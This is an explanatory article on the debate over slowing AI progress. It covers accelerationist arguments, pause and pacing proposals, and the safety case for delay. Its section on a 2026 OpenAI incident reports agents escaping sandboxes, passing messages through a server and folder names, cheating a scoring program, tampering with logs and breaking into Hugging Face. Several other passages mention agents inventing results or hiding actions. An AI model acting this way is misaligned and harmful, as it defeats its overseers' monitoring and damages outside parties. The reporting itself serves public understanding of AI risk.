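# Should AI progress be slowed? The arguments for speed, for delay, and over rebuilding power grids for AI

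## What it means to slow AI or to speed it up

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or scientific research. The most capable systems have improved quickly since about 2020, and people disagree over whether anyone should try to change the rate. Accelerationism is the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that governments should remove obstacles to this. Many of its opponents favour a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, short of stopping. For years people argued about this mostly in essays and open letters. In the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, both said that progress should slow. People also disagree over how much effort society should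 put into speeding AI up, and whether countries should go as far as rebuilding their power grids for it.

### What drives AI progress, and how fast it is going

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training sets those numbers. It begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and software adjusts the weights after each error. This is the most expensive and slowest stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever led to high scores. After training, anyone who has the weights can run the model, which engineers call inference. Deployment means offering the running model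 to users. A company trains a model once and may then run it billions of times, often on the same kinds of chip.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training

In an example with invented round numbers, 100,000 chips that each run at 40 per cent of a peak 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Doubling the number of chips or days doubles the total. The chips sit in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity, so progress also depends on interconnection, which is the study, approval and construction required before a power plant or a large electricity user can join the grid.

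AI progress depends on algorithms and data as well as compute. A training method that reaches the same ability with half the operations helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Better data (text, computer code, tasks with checkable answers) helps in a similar way. This matters for policy because the inputs multiply. If a rule froze training compute for a year while researchers halved the operations needed for a given ability, developers would end the year able to train as though their compute had doubled. If training stopped altogether while chip factories kept producing, the result would be an overhang, meaning unused capacity, such as chips or better algorithms, that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards.

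The newest input is AI itself, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems in a repeating cycle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei claimed that this had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer of that year. He is Anthropic's chief executive, so he sees more than outsiders do but also has a product to sell. He described a partial version of the cycle, with people still involved. In the full version, as Mynavi News explained the term in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), an AI would go on to make the next improvement, or its own successor, without human involvement.

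No single number measures the pace of AI progress, but one indicator is how much of the developers' own programming AI now does. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models had gone in only four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is a developer's own account. Code is also only one input to research, so a laboratory that writes five times as much may still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

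A year ago, AI agents did much worse on tests of paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that in late 2025 the best agent could fully automate 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real computer-based work from fields such as architecture, product design and video-game development. The same newsletter noted that AI systems were scoring highly on narrower benchmarks. The figure is too old to describe the systems of December 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust claims about economic effect that rest on high test scores.

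OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N pieces, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece just before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5, and lower is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on it. But perplexity depends on which text the tester picks, and reinforcement learning can give a model new skills without making it better at predicting text.

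### The range of policies

Most proposals about the pace of AI fit somewhere on one scale, from the strongest push to the strongest brake.

| Option | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidise | Public money makes AI arrive sooner | A government pays for power lines to data centres |
| Remove obstacles | New rules let private builders move faster | A regulator shortens interconnection |
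| Leave alone | No policy aims at the pace | Existing law applies, whatever it does to speed |
| Decline to help | A person or body withholds effort or money | An engineer turns down a job at an AI company |
| Slow | Development continues at a lower rate | A developer must wait some weeks before using a new model to build the next |
| Pause | A defined activity stops for a time | Nobody trains models above a set size for six months |
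| Ban | An activity stops with no end date | A law prohibits the development of superintelligence |

A pause applies to particular activities. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain research and development activities, and other developers hear of it and respond too. Bans can also have conditions. The best-known call for one came in 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. More than 50,000 people signed its demand for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking), which included conditions for lifting the ban. Unlike a six-month pause, which expires on its own, the ban would stay in place until someone acted to lift it.

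Pacing, a term AI companies and their staff adopted in 2026, belongs at "slow" on the scale. It means tying the rate of frontier development to evidence that safeguards have kept up. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Supporters of differential development want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, rather than change the speed of all technology, so their position falls outside the scale. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, nevertheless counted it as a form of slowing dangerous AI, along with reducing the general speed of progress and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Two people who say they want to slow AI may therefore want different things.

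The distinction that causes the most confusion is between declining to help AI progress and slowing it. A legislature that votes down a subsidy for data-centre power lines has not slowed AI, because developers continue at the rate their own money allows. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, found that people around her who feared the technology were happy to avoid speeding it up but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it. The distinction blurs when many people decline to help. Grace's list of ways to slow AI begins with not devoting one's career or fortune to advancing it, and progress would slow if enough engineers and investors made that choice.

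People can also disagree about the baseline for judging whether a policy slows AI or speeds it up. If a planning rule written years ago to protect wildlife delays a data centre by two years, the developer will say the rule slows AI, and the neighbours will say that repealing it would favour AI companies. It is more useful to compare a policy with what would happen under present law and spending. By that standard, keeping the rule neither slows AI nor speeds it up. Someone can therefore oppose a public programme to build power grids for AI and still reject every proposal to slow AI.

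### Training, deployment and construction

Even people who all mean "slow" may have different activities in mind. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. This slowed frontier training but not releases to customers. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer pointed out that Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Any effect on capabilities will show up in 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses "paused" for this delay, which Amodei announced in an essay rejecting a pause of AI development. Both usages are defensible, since one activity stopped for a time while development as a whole continued.

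Slowing deployment, by contrast, restricts access to models that already exist. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with export controls. It also reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of the Anthropic models. Users lost access at once, but a restriction on release does not by itself stop a developer from training a successor.

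Limits on construction take effect more slowly than either. A data-centre moratorium is a temporary government halt on approving or building new data centres. Singapore imposed one in 2019 out of concern for land and electricity, not to hold back AI, so it falls outside the definition of a slowdown. It began accepting applications again in 2022. A good deal of building moved across the border to Malaysia. A moratorium over a wide enough area would eventually restrict compute, though developers would go on training models in existing data centres.

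### The debate from 2022 to 2026

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone applied a double standard. They would readily try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismiss slowing AI as too ambitious. She claimed no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but she argued that the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved a decent amount of thought before anyone rejected it.

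Three months later it reached a mass audience through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. This open letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its page lists 31,810 signatures. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreed limit) has been a sticking point ever since. Yoshua Bengio's signature carried weight because he is one of the pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that an unexpected acceleration had moved him to sign, and that he probably would not have done so a year earlier. No major developer paused. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because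 the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside firms (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published the next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and Willison later recorded 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

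The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down and took no position on when the tools should be used, though headlines made the request sound larger than it was.

The company heads went further in September. On 12 September Amodei argued that the industry should slow its improvement of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day, and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Three days later Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress, Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026).

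More specific ideas followed in November. On the 22nd Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, set partly in terms of perplexity, until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* that he did not say where the first limit should lie. On the 30th Amodei (2026) announced the training delay and outlined principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

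### Three questions that people run together

Whether slower progress would be better, whether it is possible, and who should decide are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. Amodei answered the first two together when he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Each claim needs its own support, because a policy can be desirable without being feasible, or the reverse. Grace was objecting to a related mistake, in which people doubted that the world could coordinate and ended the discussion before asking how valuable coordination would be.

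Whether slower progress would be better can depend on whose progress slows. One of the standard objections that Grace set out is that a campaign for restraint will mostly restrain the careful developers and leave the reckless ones to arrive first. If that is right, a slowdown could be good if everyone joined but harmful if only a few did. Axios's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, because each company gains by pressing on whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

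The question of who should decide gets the least attention, and the proposals of 2026 differ on it. The staff who signed in July turned to the US government and, through it, to other countries. Pachocki wants the companies to agree on limits among themselves. Altman wrote on 30 November that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, but he did not name a body to do it. For now, the companies decide. Anthropic alone judges when its security work is good enough for training to begin, as the programmer at Tech Trenches complained. Elected politicians have not settled the matter. President Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, while the Democrats who won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections may try to write some.

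## What accelerationists argue

Accelerationists agree that AI progress should not be slowed, but for different reasons. Some argue from physics and others from the economics of growth. Many care most about who would end up controlling AI. They made most of these arguments in 2022 and 2023, in a few texts written for the internet.

### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, went public in May 2022 with a tweet by someone calling himself Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The podcast Bankless later introduced him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic. The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many effective altruists worry about AI. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023),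 the transcript of an online conversation, Jezos recalled that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and everyone else who, as he saw it, wanted to control people's lives.

He published the fullest statement of the philosophy, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in his newsletter in July 2022. It starts from work by the physicist Jeremy England, which the notes interpret to mean that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more usable energy and turn it into disorder. Living things do this, intelligence makes them better at it, and companies and markets do it on a larger scale. The notes conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping this process along.

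That last step is weak because what people ought to do does not follow from what physical systems tend to do. One reader replied beneath the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reported that supporters answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if the outcome is certain, it will come whether or not anyone hurries, so this answer gives no reason to accelerate.

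Marc Andreessen co-founded the early web company Netscape and later the investment firm a16z, so he has a financial stake in new technology. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He expected free markets to drive most of this development. His list of enemies included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) found his argument about the harm of slowing down powerful but the list of enemies self-defeating.

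Andreessen put Jezos at the head of his list of "patron saints", but the two differ on humanity's place in the future. Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets "pro-human" and hopes for a population of 50 billion or more. E/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, according to its notes, and Jezos expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says Jezos does not welcome an AI that kills everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. According to the notes, unconscious forms of higher intelligence would lose out in evolution anyway. Nobody has tested that claim, and if it is wrong, acceleration could lead to a world with less consciousness.

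Supporters also differ in how far they would go in practice. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, one describes himself as a radical libertarian at heart but more moderate in real politics. Andreessen's firm, a16z, still backs his manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 conversation, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which he and his co-founder defend it. President Trump is also hostile to broad restrictions. Not everyone who opposes a pause is an accelerationist. Amodei, for example, rejects a pause but still wants AI to improve more slowly.

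### Growth and the cost of holding back

Andreessen's economic argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Living standards rise over the long run only if economies grow.
2. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology.
3. Rich countries are losing population, and the use of resources has limits.
4. Lasting growth therefore depends on technology, and AI helps to solve problems in every other field.
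5. So restraining AI makes people worse off, unless someone can show otherwise.

One argument for speed draws on a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value. If that holds for AI, everyone else loses about $49 for each dollar a developer loses by waiting.

The historical record supports much of this. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the blockchain network Ethereum, criticizes e/acc but accepts most of the economic argument. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he points to a century of rising life expectancy, in which two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as temporary dips. He thinks that delaying technology in general by even ten years would do enormous harm.

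An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, argues that pausing AI would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise the growth rate at least tenfold, and AI would then supply nearly all growth. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing at 20 per cent doubles in under four.

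Technology's good record on average does not show that every technology is beneficial. Buterin considers AI fundamentally different from the telephone or the printing press because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake people's own and, at worst, cause human extinction. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of that at 5 to 10 per cent on average. Extinction would end AI's benefits along with everything else, whereas a delay would only postpone them. Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if someone prevents the AI. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked in reply about the lives that AI could end. If most of a technology's benefit goes to people other than its developer, as Nordhaus's figure indicates, most of the harm may too,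 and the developer then has too little reason to consider either when deciding how fast to go.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. If so, little would be lost by halting the training of frontier models for a few months, since businesses would still be learning to use the existing ones.

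The argument from growth still supports a presumption against restraining AI. Anyone who wants to restrain it must give a reason, and the larger AI's likely benefits are, the stronger that reason must be. To justify maximum speed, an accelerationist must also argue that AI's dangers are small or that going slower would not reduce them, and the economics of growth cannot settle either point.

### Whether anyone knows enough to steer

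The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central office can gather it. Andreessen applies this to technology, arguing that no official can tell in advance which uses of AI will prove valuable, and that buyers and sellers find out by trying them. On this view, people should use a technology first and fix problems afterwards.

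*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a stronger claim. Even a government that could watch everything would fail, because it would have to reason with models simple enough for people to understand, and society is too chaotic for those. The notes also borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, in this form:

rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

If two companies of equal size grow at 2 and 10 per cent a year, their average growth is 6 per cent. A year later the faster company makes up about 52 per cent of the total, which lifts the average to about 6.15 per cent. If both had grown at 6 per cent, the average would not have changed. Rules that make everyone do the same thing remove the variety that drives this improvement.

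But "fitness" here only means growth. A company can grow quickly by selling something that damages its customers or their neighbours, and selection will still favour it. The commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the dispute depended entirely on whether markets alone make AI serve people's interests. Markets do so fairly well when buyers can judge a product and bear the consequences of a bad choice, but they lack this check when the harm falls on strangers.

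Buterin agrees that later technology often repairs the damage done by earlier technology, but he denies that this happens automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. London's air became cleaner after the Great Smog of 1952 because people set out to clean it. The damage in both cases also built up over years, and enough people survived to deal with it. If a sufficiently capable AI turned against people, they might not get a second chance. *AI as Normal Technology* supports the accelerationists on this point, because if AI's effects do take decades, there is time to correct mistakes, though less is then lost by delay.

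Hayek's point is still an argument against detailed rules. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) discusses SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model, V3, for $6 million by Buterin's figure. Developers were also shifting spending from training to inference. The bill was based on the state of the field when it was written, which soon changed.

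Applied evenly, the argument that planners know too little favours leaving the pace of AI alone rather than maximising it. If officials cannot know which technologies to hold back, they also cannot know which to push, and a government that pays for power lines so that AI arrives sooner is steering too. Andreessen is not always consistent about this. He praises President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which was a highly centralised plan.

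### Temporary controls that stay

Nuclear power is also Andreessen's main example of caution that never ended. The plants Nixon wanted were never built, which Andreessen blames on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence it is safe.

Accelerationists argue that officials in charge of a temporary restriction have good reason to extend it and little reason to lift it, because regulators are blamed more for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful. A harmful approval causes a scandal. When an agency blocks something useful, it rarely hears from the people who lost out, such as the would-be founders of companies that never opened, because most of them don't know who they are. Buterin sees this in medicine, where twenty deaths in a failed experiment are treated as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths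 from a delayed treatment are treated as a statistic.

The nuclear case is weaker evidence than Andreessen suggests. High costs or weak demand can stop plants from being built, as regulation can, and he offers a list of recommended thinkers in place of endnotes. Some controls do end, as Singapore's halt on new data centres did after about three years. Much depends on whether a control expires if nobody acts, like a six-month pause, or stays until someone lifts it, like an open-ended ban.

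Buterin, by contrast, thinks a general slowdown is unstable in any world short of a totalitarian one, because whoever cheats most, or finds the most plausible excuse to carry on, gets ahead. He grants that some restraint has worked for a time, including the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but doubts it can work indefinitely. If he is right, a government that wants to slow AI should worry at least as much about its rules weakening as about their lasting too long.

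The risk that restrictions become permanent is a good reason to give each one an end date and make its supporters win the argument again when that date arrives. This objection rules out some bans, but it mostly doesn't apply to a pause that expires unless renewed. It also gives no reason to develop AI faster than developers would anyway.

### Who holds the controls

Accelerationists distrust anyone who might be put in charge of limiting AI's pace. If a government decides who may train a large model, it gains power over everyone who needs one. Large companies can afford to comply and help write the rules, so the limit protects them from smaller rivals, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Since AI may become a main source of power, those still allowed to build it could come to dominate everyone else. The e/acc notes add that a top-down system fails badly if its leaders are corrupt.

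People who fear AI have more reason to take this argument seriously than any other, and Buterin does. He observed in 2023 that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that the same methods would let a political elite of 500 keep control of a whole country. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and replacing them with machines would remove that check. He thinks armed forces are the most likely culprits in a catastrophe involving superintelligence, as he wrote in his 2025 essay. Governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules.

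Yet leaving AI alone may concentrate power just as much. Andreessen says that markets prevent monopolies, but Buterin points to the deliberate effort this took on Ethereum. Its users worked for years to stop any one program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70 per cent to under 45. He thinks recursive self-improvement could let the strongest AI pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

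Some people object more to a monopoly on advanced AI than to slower progress. Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised for ten years by a single body, such as a company, a government or an international group. Most voters chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. The voters were whoever happened to see the polls, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

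Fear of concentrated power is therefore a strong reason to oppose licences for a favoured few and exemptions for the military. Pachocki's idea that developers agree on limits among themselves is open to the same objection, because the companies already ahead would set the limits. The objection is weaker against a rule that binds every developer equally, though someone would still have to enforce it. Fear of concentrated power supports maximum speed only if a fast race would spread power more widely than a slow one, and Buterin gives some reason to expect the opposite.

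### Accelerating some things and not others

Buterin calls his own position d/acc, where the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He shares the accelerationists' optimism about technology but not the view that all of it should speed up together. He traces d/acc to differential development, which effective altruists had already proposed and Oxford researchers set out at length in 2022, but he puts more emphasis on democracy.

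He asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. He thinks that when defence is easy, communities can stay free without a strong ruler to guard them, as the Swiss did behind their mountains. He sorts defensive technology into four areas: sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people tell truth from falsehood. One such tool is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, whose algorithm shows a correction only when users who normally disagree rate it as helpful.

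A disease outbreak is an example of how this could replace controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would infect three others. If better ventilation and air filters halve that to 1.5, and enough people choose to stay at home after taking cheap tests to cut it by another 40 per cent, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies away without any government ordering people indoors.

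The hard part is deciding what counts as defensive. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who break in. Someone has to decide which projects qualify, which again raises the problem that planners know too little. Buterin admits that the categories have unclear boundaries but thinks they are clear enough to be useful, as "freedom" is. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that the idea can last, because it relies on builders choosing only protective projects and on their peers continuing to admire them for it, while incentives usually shape culture. Buterin has since worked extensively on ways to fund useful projects that no company would pay for.

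Critics concerned with AI safety objected that the world could build all these defences in fifty years but may not have that long. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they argued, speeding up the good technologies will not be enough, and someone has to slow the dangerous ones. Buterin found this the most compelling objection he received. In January 2025 he responded with two measures he would accept if the risk proved high and the time short.

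He would start with legal liability, so that people harmed by AI could sue its users and perhaps its suppliers or developers. He also suggests holding owners responsible for equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a strong motive to secure it. An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to predict which model or method will cause trouble.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. At a tenth of the computing power, a training run that now takes 100 days would take 1,000. Large AI chips would contain a component that shuts them down unless three international institutions all sign an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would apply to every chip in the world or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Each institution would also have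 a veto, and an accelerationist can fairly ask what would make all three switch the chips back on. Buterin does not expect either measure to hold for long, because whatever needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. He wants to use them to gain time for building defences.

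## The case for slowing: safety work needs time

Buterin would cut the world's computing power to gain time to build defences, and most others who want slower AI also have a use for the time in mind. Their argument requires three claims to be true: AI capabilities are improving faster than the means to understand and secure them, people would use the extra time to narrow that gap, and the delay would not create a greater danger than it removed. Someone who accepts that there is a gap can still doubt that a year would narrow it, or worry about what happens when the year is over.

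### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented evidence of a gap comes from a test that went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a command line. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped their sandboxes broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's technical report, they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks.

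OpenAI had missed two months of warnings. On 8 May it unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, a spreadsheet that depended on web links the agent could not open. The agent tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this.

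On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to leave messages, in folder names, and got onto the internet again.

At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, gained administrator control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in.

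OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. The break-in was an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents developed a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. Another account by an investigator, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes expecting little more than agents occasionally coming across one another's files, but the team found several working communication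 systems.

Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for this work. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI set the terms, restricted the inquiry to that one week and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The public depends on OpenAI's own account for everything that happened in May and June.

### Whether the gap is manageable

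OpenAI reasonably argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected this activity as unsafe, and that the model behind most of it was a research prototype it never meant to release. The attack did not affect customers' data. If this defence fully explains the incident, companies need to guard their internal tests as carefully as their products, which takes engineering work but no scientific breakthrough. The defence is weakest on the alert of 27 June, when a detector worked and people investigated what it had found, but let the test continue.

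Other evidence also suggests that the danger is still modest. Much of it concerns alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical person would want. But he was very worried about future systems, and he wrote this eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. More recently, METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

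The attack was an extreme case of a more common problem, though. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that in May 2026, METR described 44 incidents in which agents at major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, and others had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents are few compared with all the tasks the companies' agents perform, but companies can only report the incidents they notice.

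It is harder to show that the gap is growing. Companies are running more agents and watching them more closely, so reports of misbehaviour would become more frequent even if each agent behaved as well as before. Severity is therefore a better guide than frequency. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR investigation and had read the agents' messages, compared the attack with the incidents of six months earlier and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), though this is one expert's impression.

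The attack and the faster progress that he attributes to recursive self-improvement persuaded Amodei in September that AI had to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for the dates or the damage, so the estimate is best read as an informed worry. It assumes that abilities will rise while alignment stays the same, which is plausible because OpenAI patched the server in July and its agents were back on the internet within days.

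### What the extra time would be for

Amodei judges any slowdown by what people would do with the time, which is why he dismisses the pause proposed in 2023. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking, so studying their alignment risks was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do all these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

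Amodei named four uses for the time, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* listed as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Operational excellence means not making avoidable mistakes. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes him admitting that milder incidents at Anthropic came partly from failing to filter out broken training environments. A training environment is a task and the program that scores it. If the task is impossible, or the program accepts wrong answers, training can reward a model for cheating. OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May was broken in this way.

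Alignment work looks for training methods that give a model the intended aims. Interpretability studies what the numbers inside a model are doing. Amodei wrote that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of this, so they mostly judge a model by its behaviour, which is risky if it behaves differently when nobody is checking. Testing has also become harder. The agents in ExploitGym attacked the scoring program, and a score is unreliable if the model can change it.

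A company could hire more safety researchers without slowing down, and that would be enough for some safety work. But researchers cannot study a model before it exists, and some studies take a long time however many people work on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes nine months to understand a new model well and that a better one appears every four months. By the time researchers understand one model, two newer ones will be out. Doubling the staff would help only if it shortened the nine months, while slower releases would help even if it didn't.

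Not everyone accepts Amodei's account of 2023. In October of that year, Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who worked on AI risk, argued in *We're not ready* that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of the day. Amodei also says that slowing down gives society time for public debate about how to use AI. That debate would have been just as useful in 2023, when people had more time to decide.

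A larger disagreement is over how much time safety work needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and he doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make AI safe. How much time is needed depends on what kind of problem alignment is. A year of better habits could prevent many failures if most resemble the ones at OpenAI, where staff saw a warning and carried on, but a year might produce no progress if alignment needs a discovery that nobody has made.

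Even then, a short delay might be worth something. Grace noticed that people tend to treat a temporary slowdown as though it added no time. An extra year of research raises the chance of a discovery by some amount, and whether that increase justifies a year without AI's benefits is a separate question.

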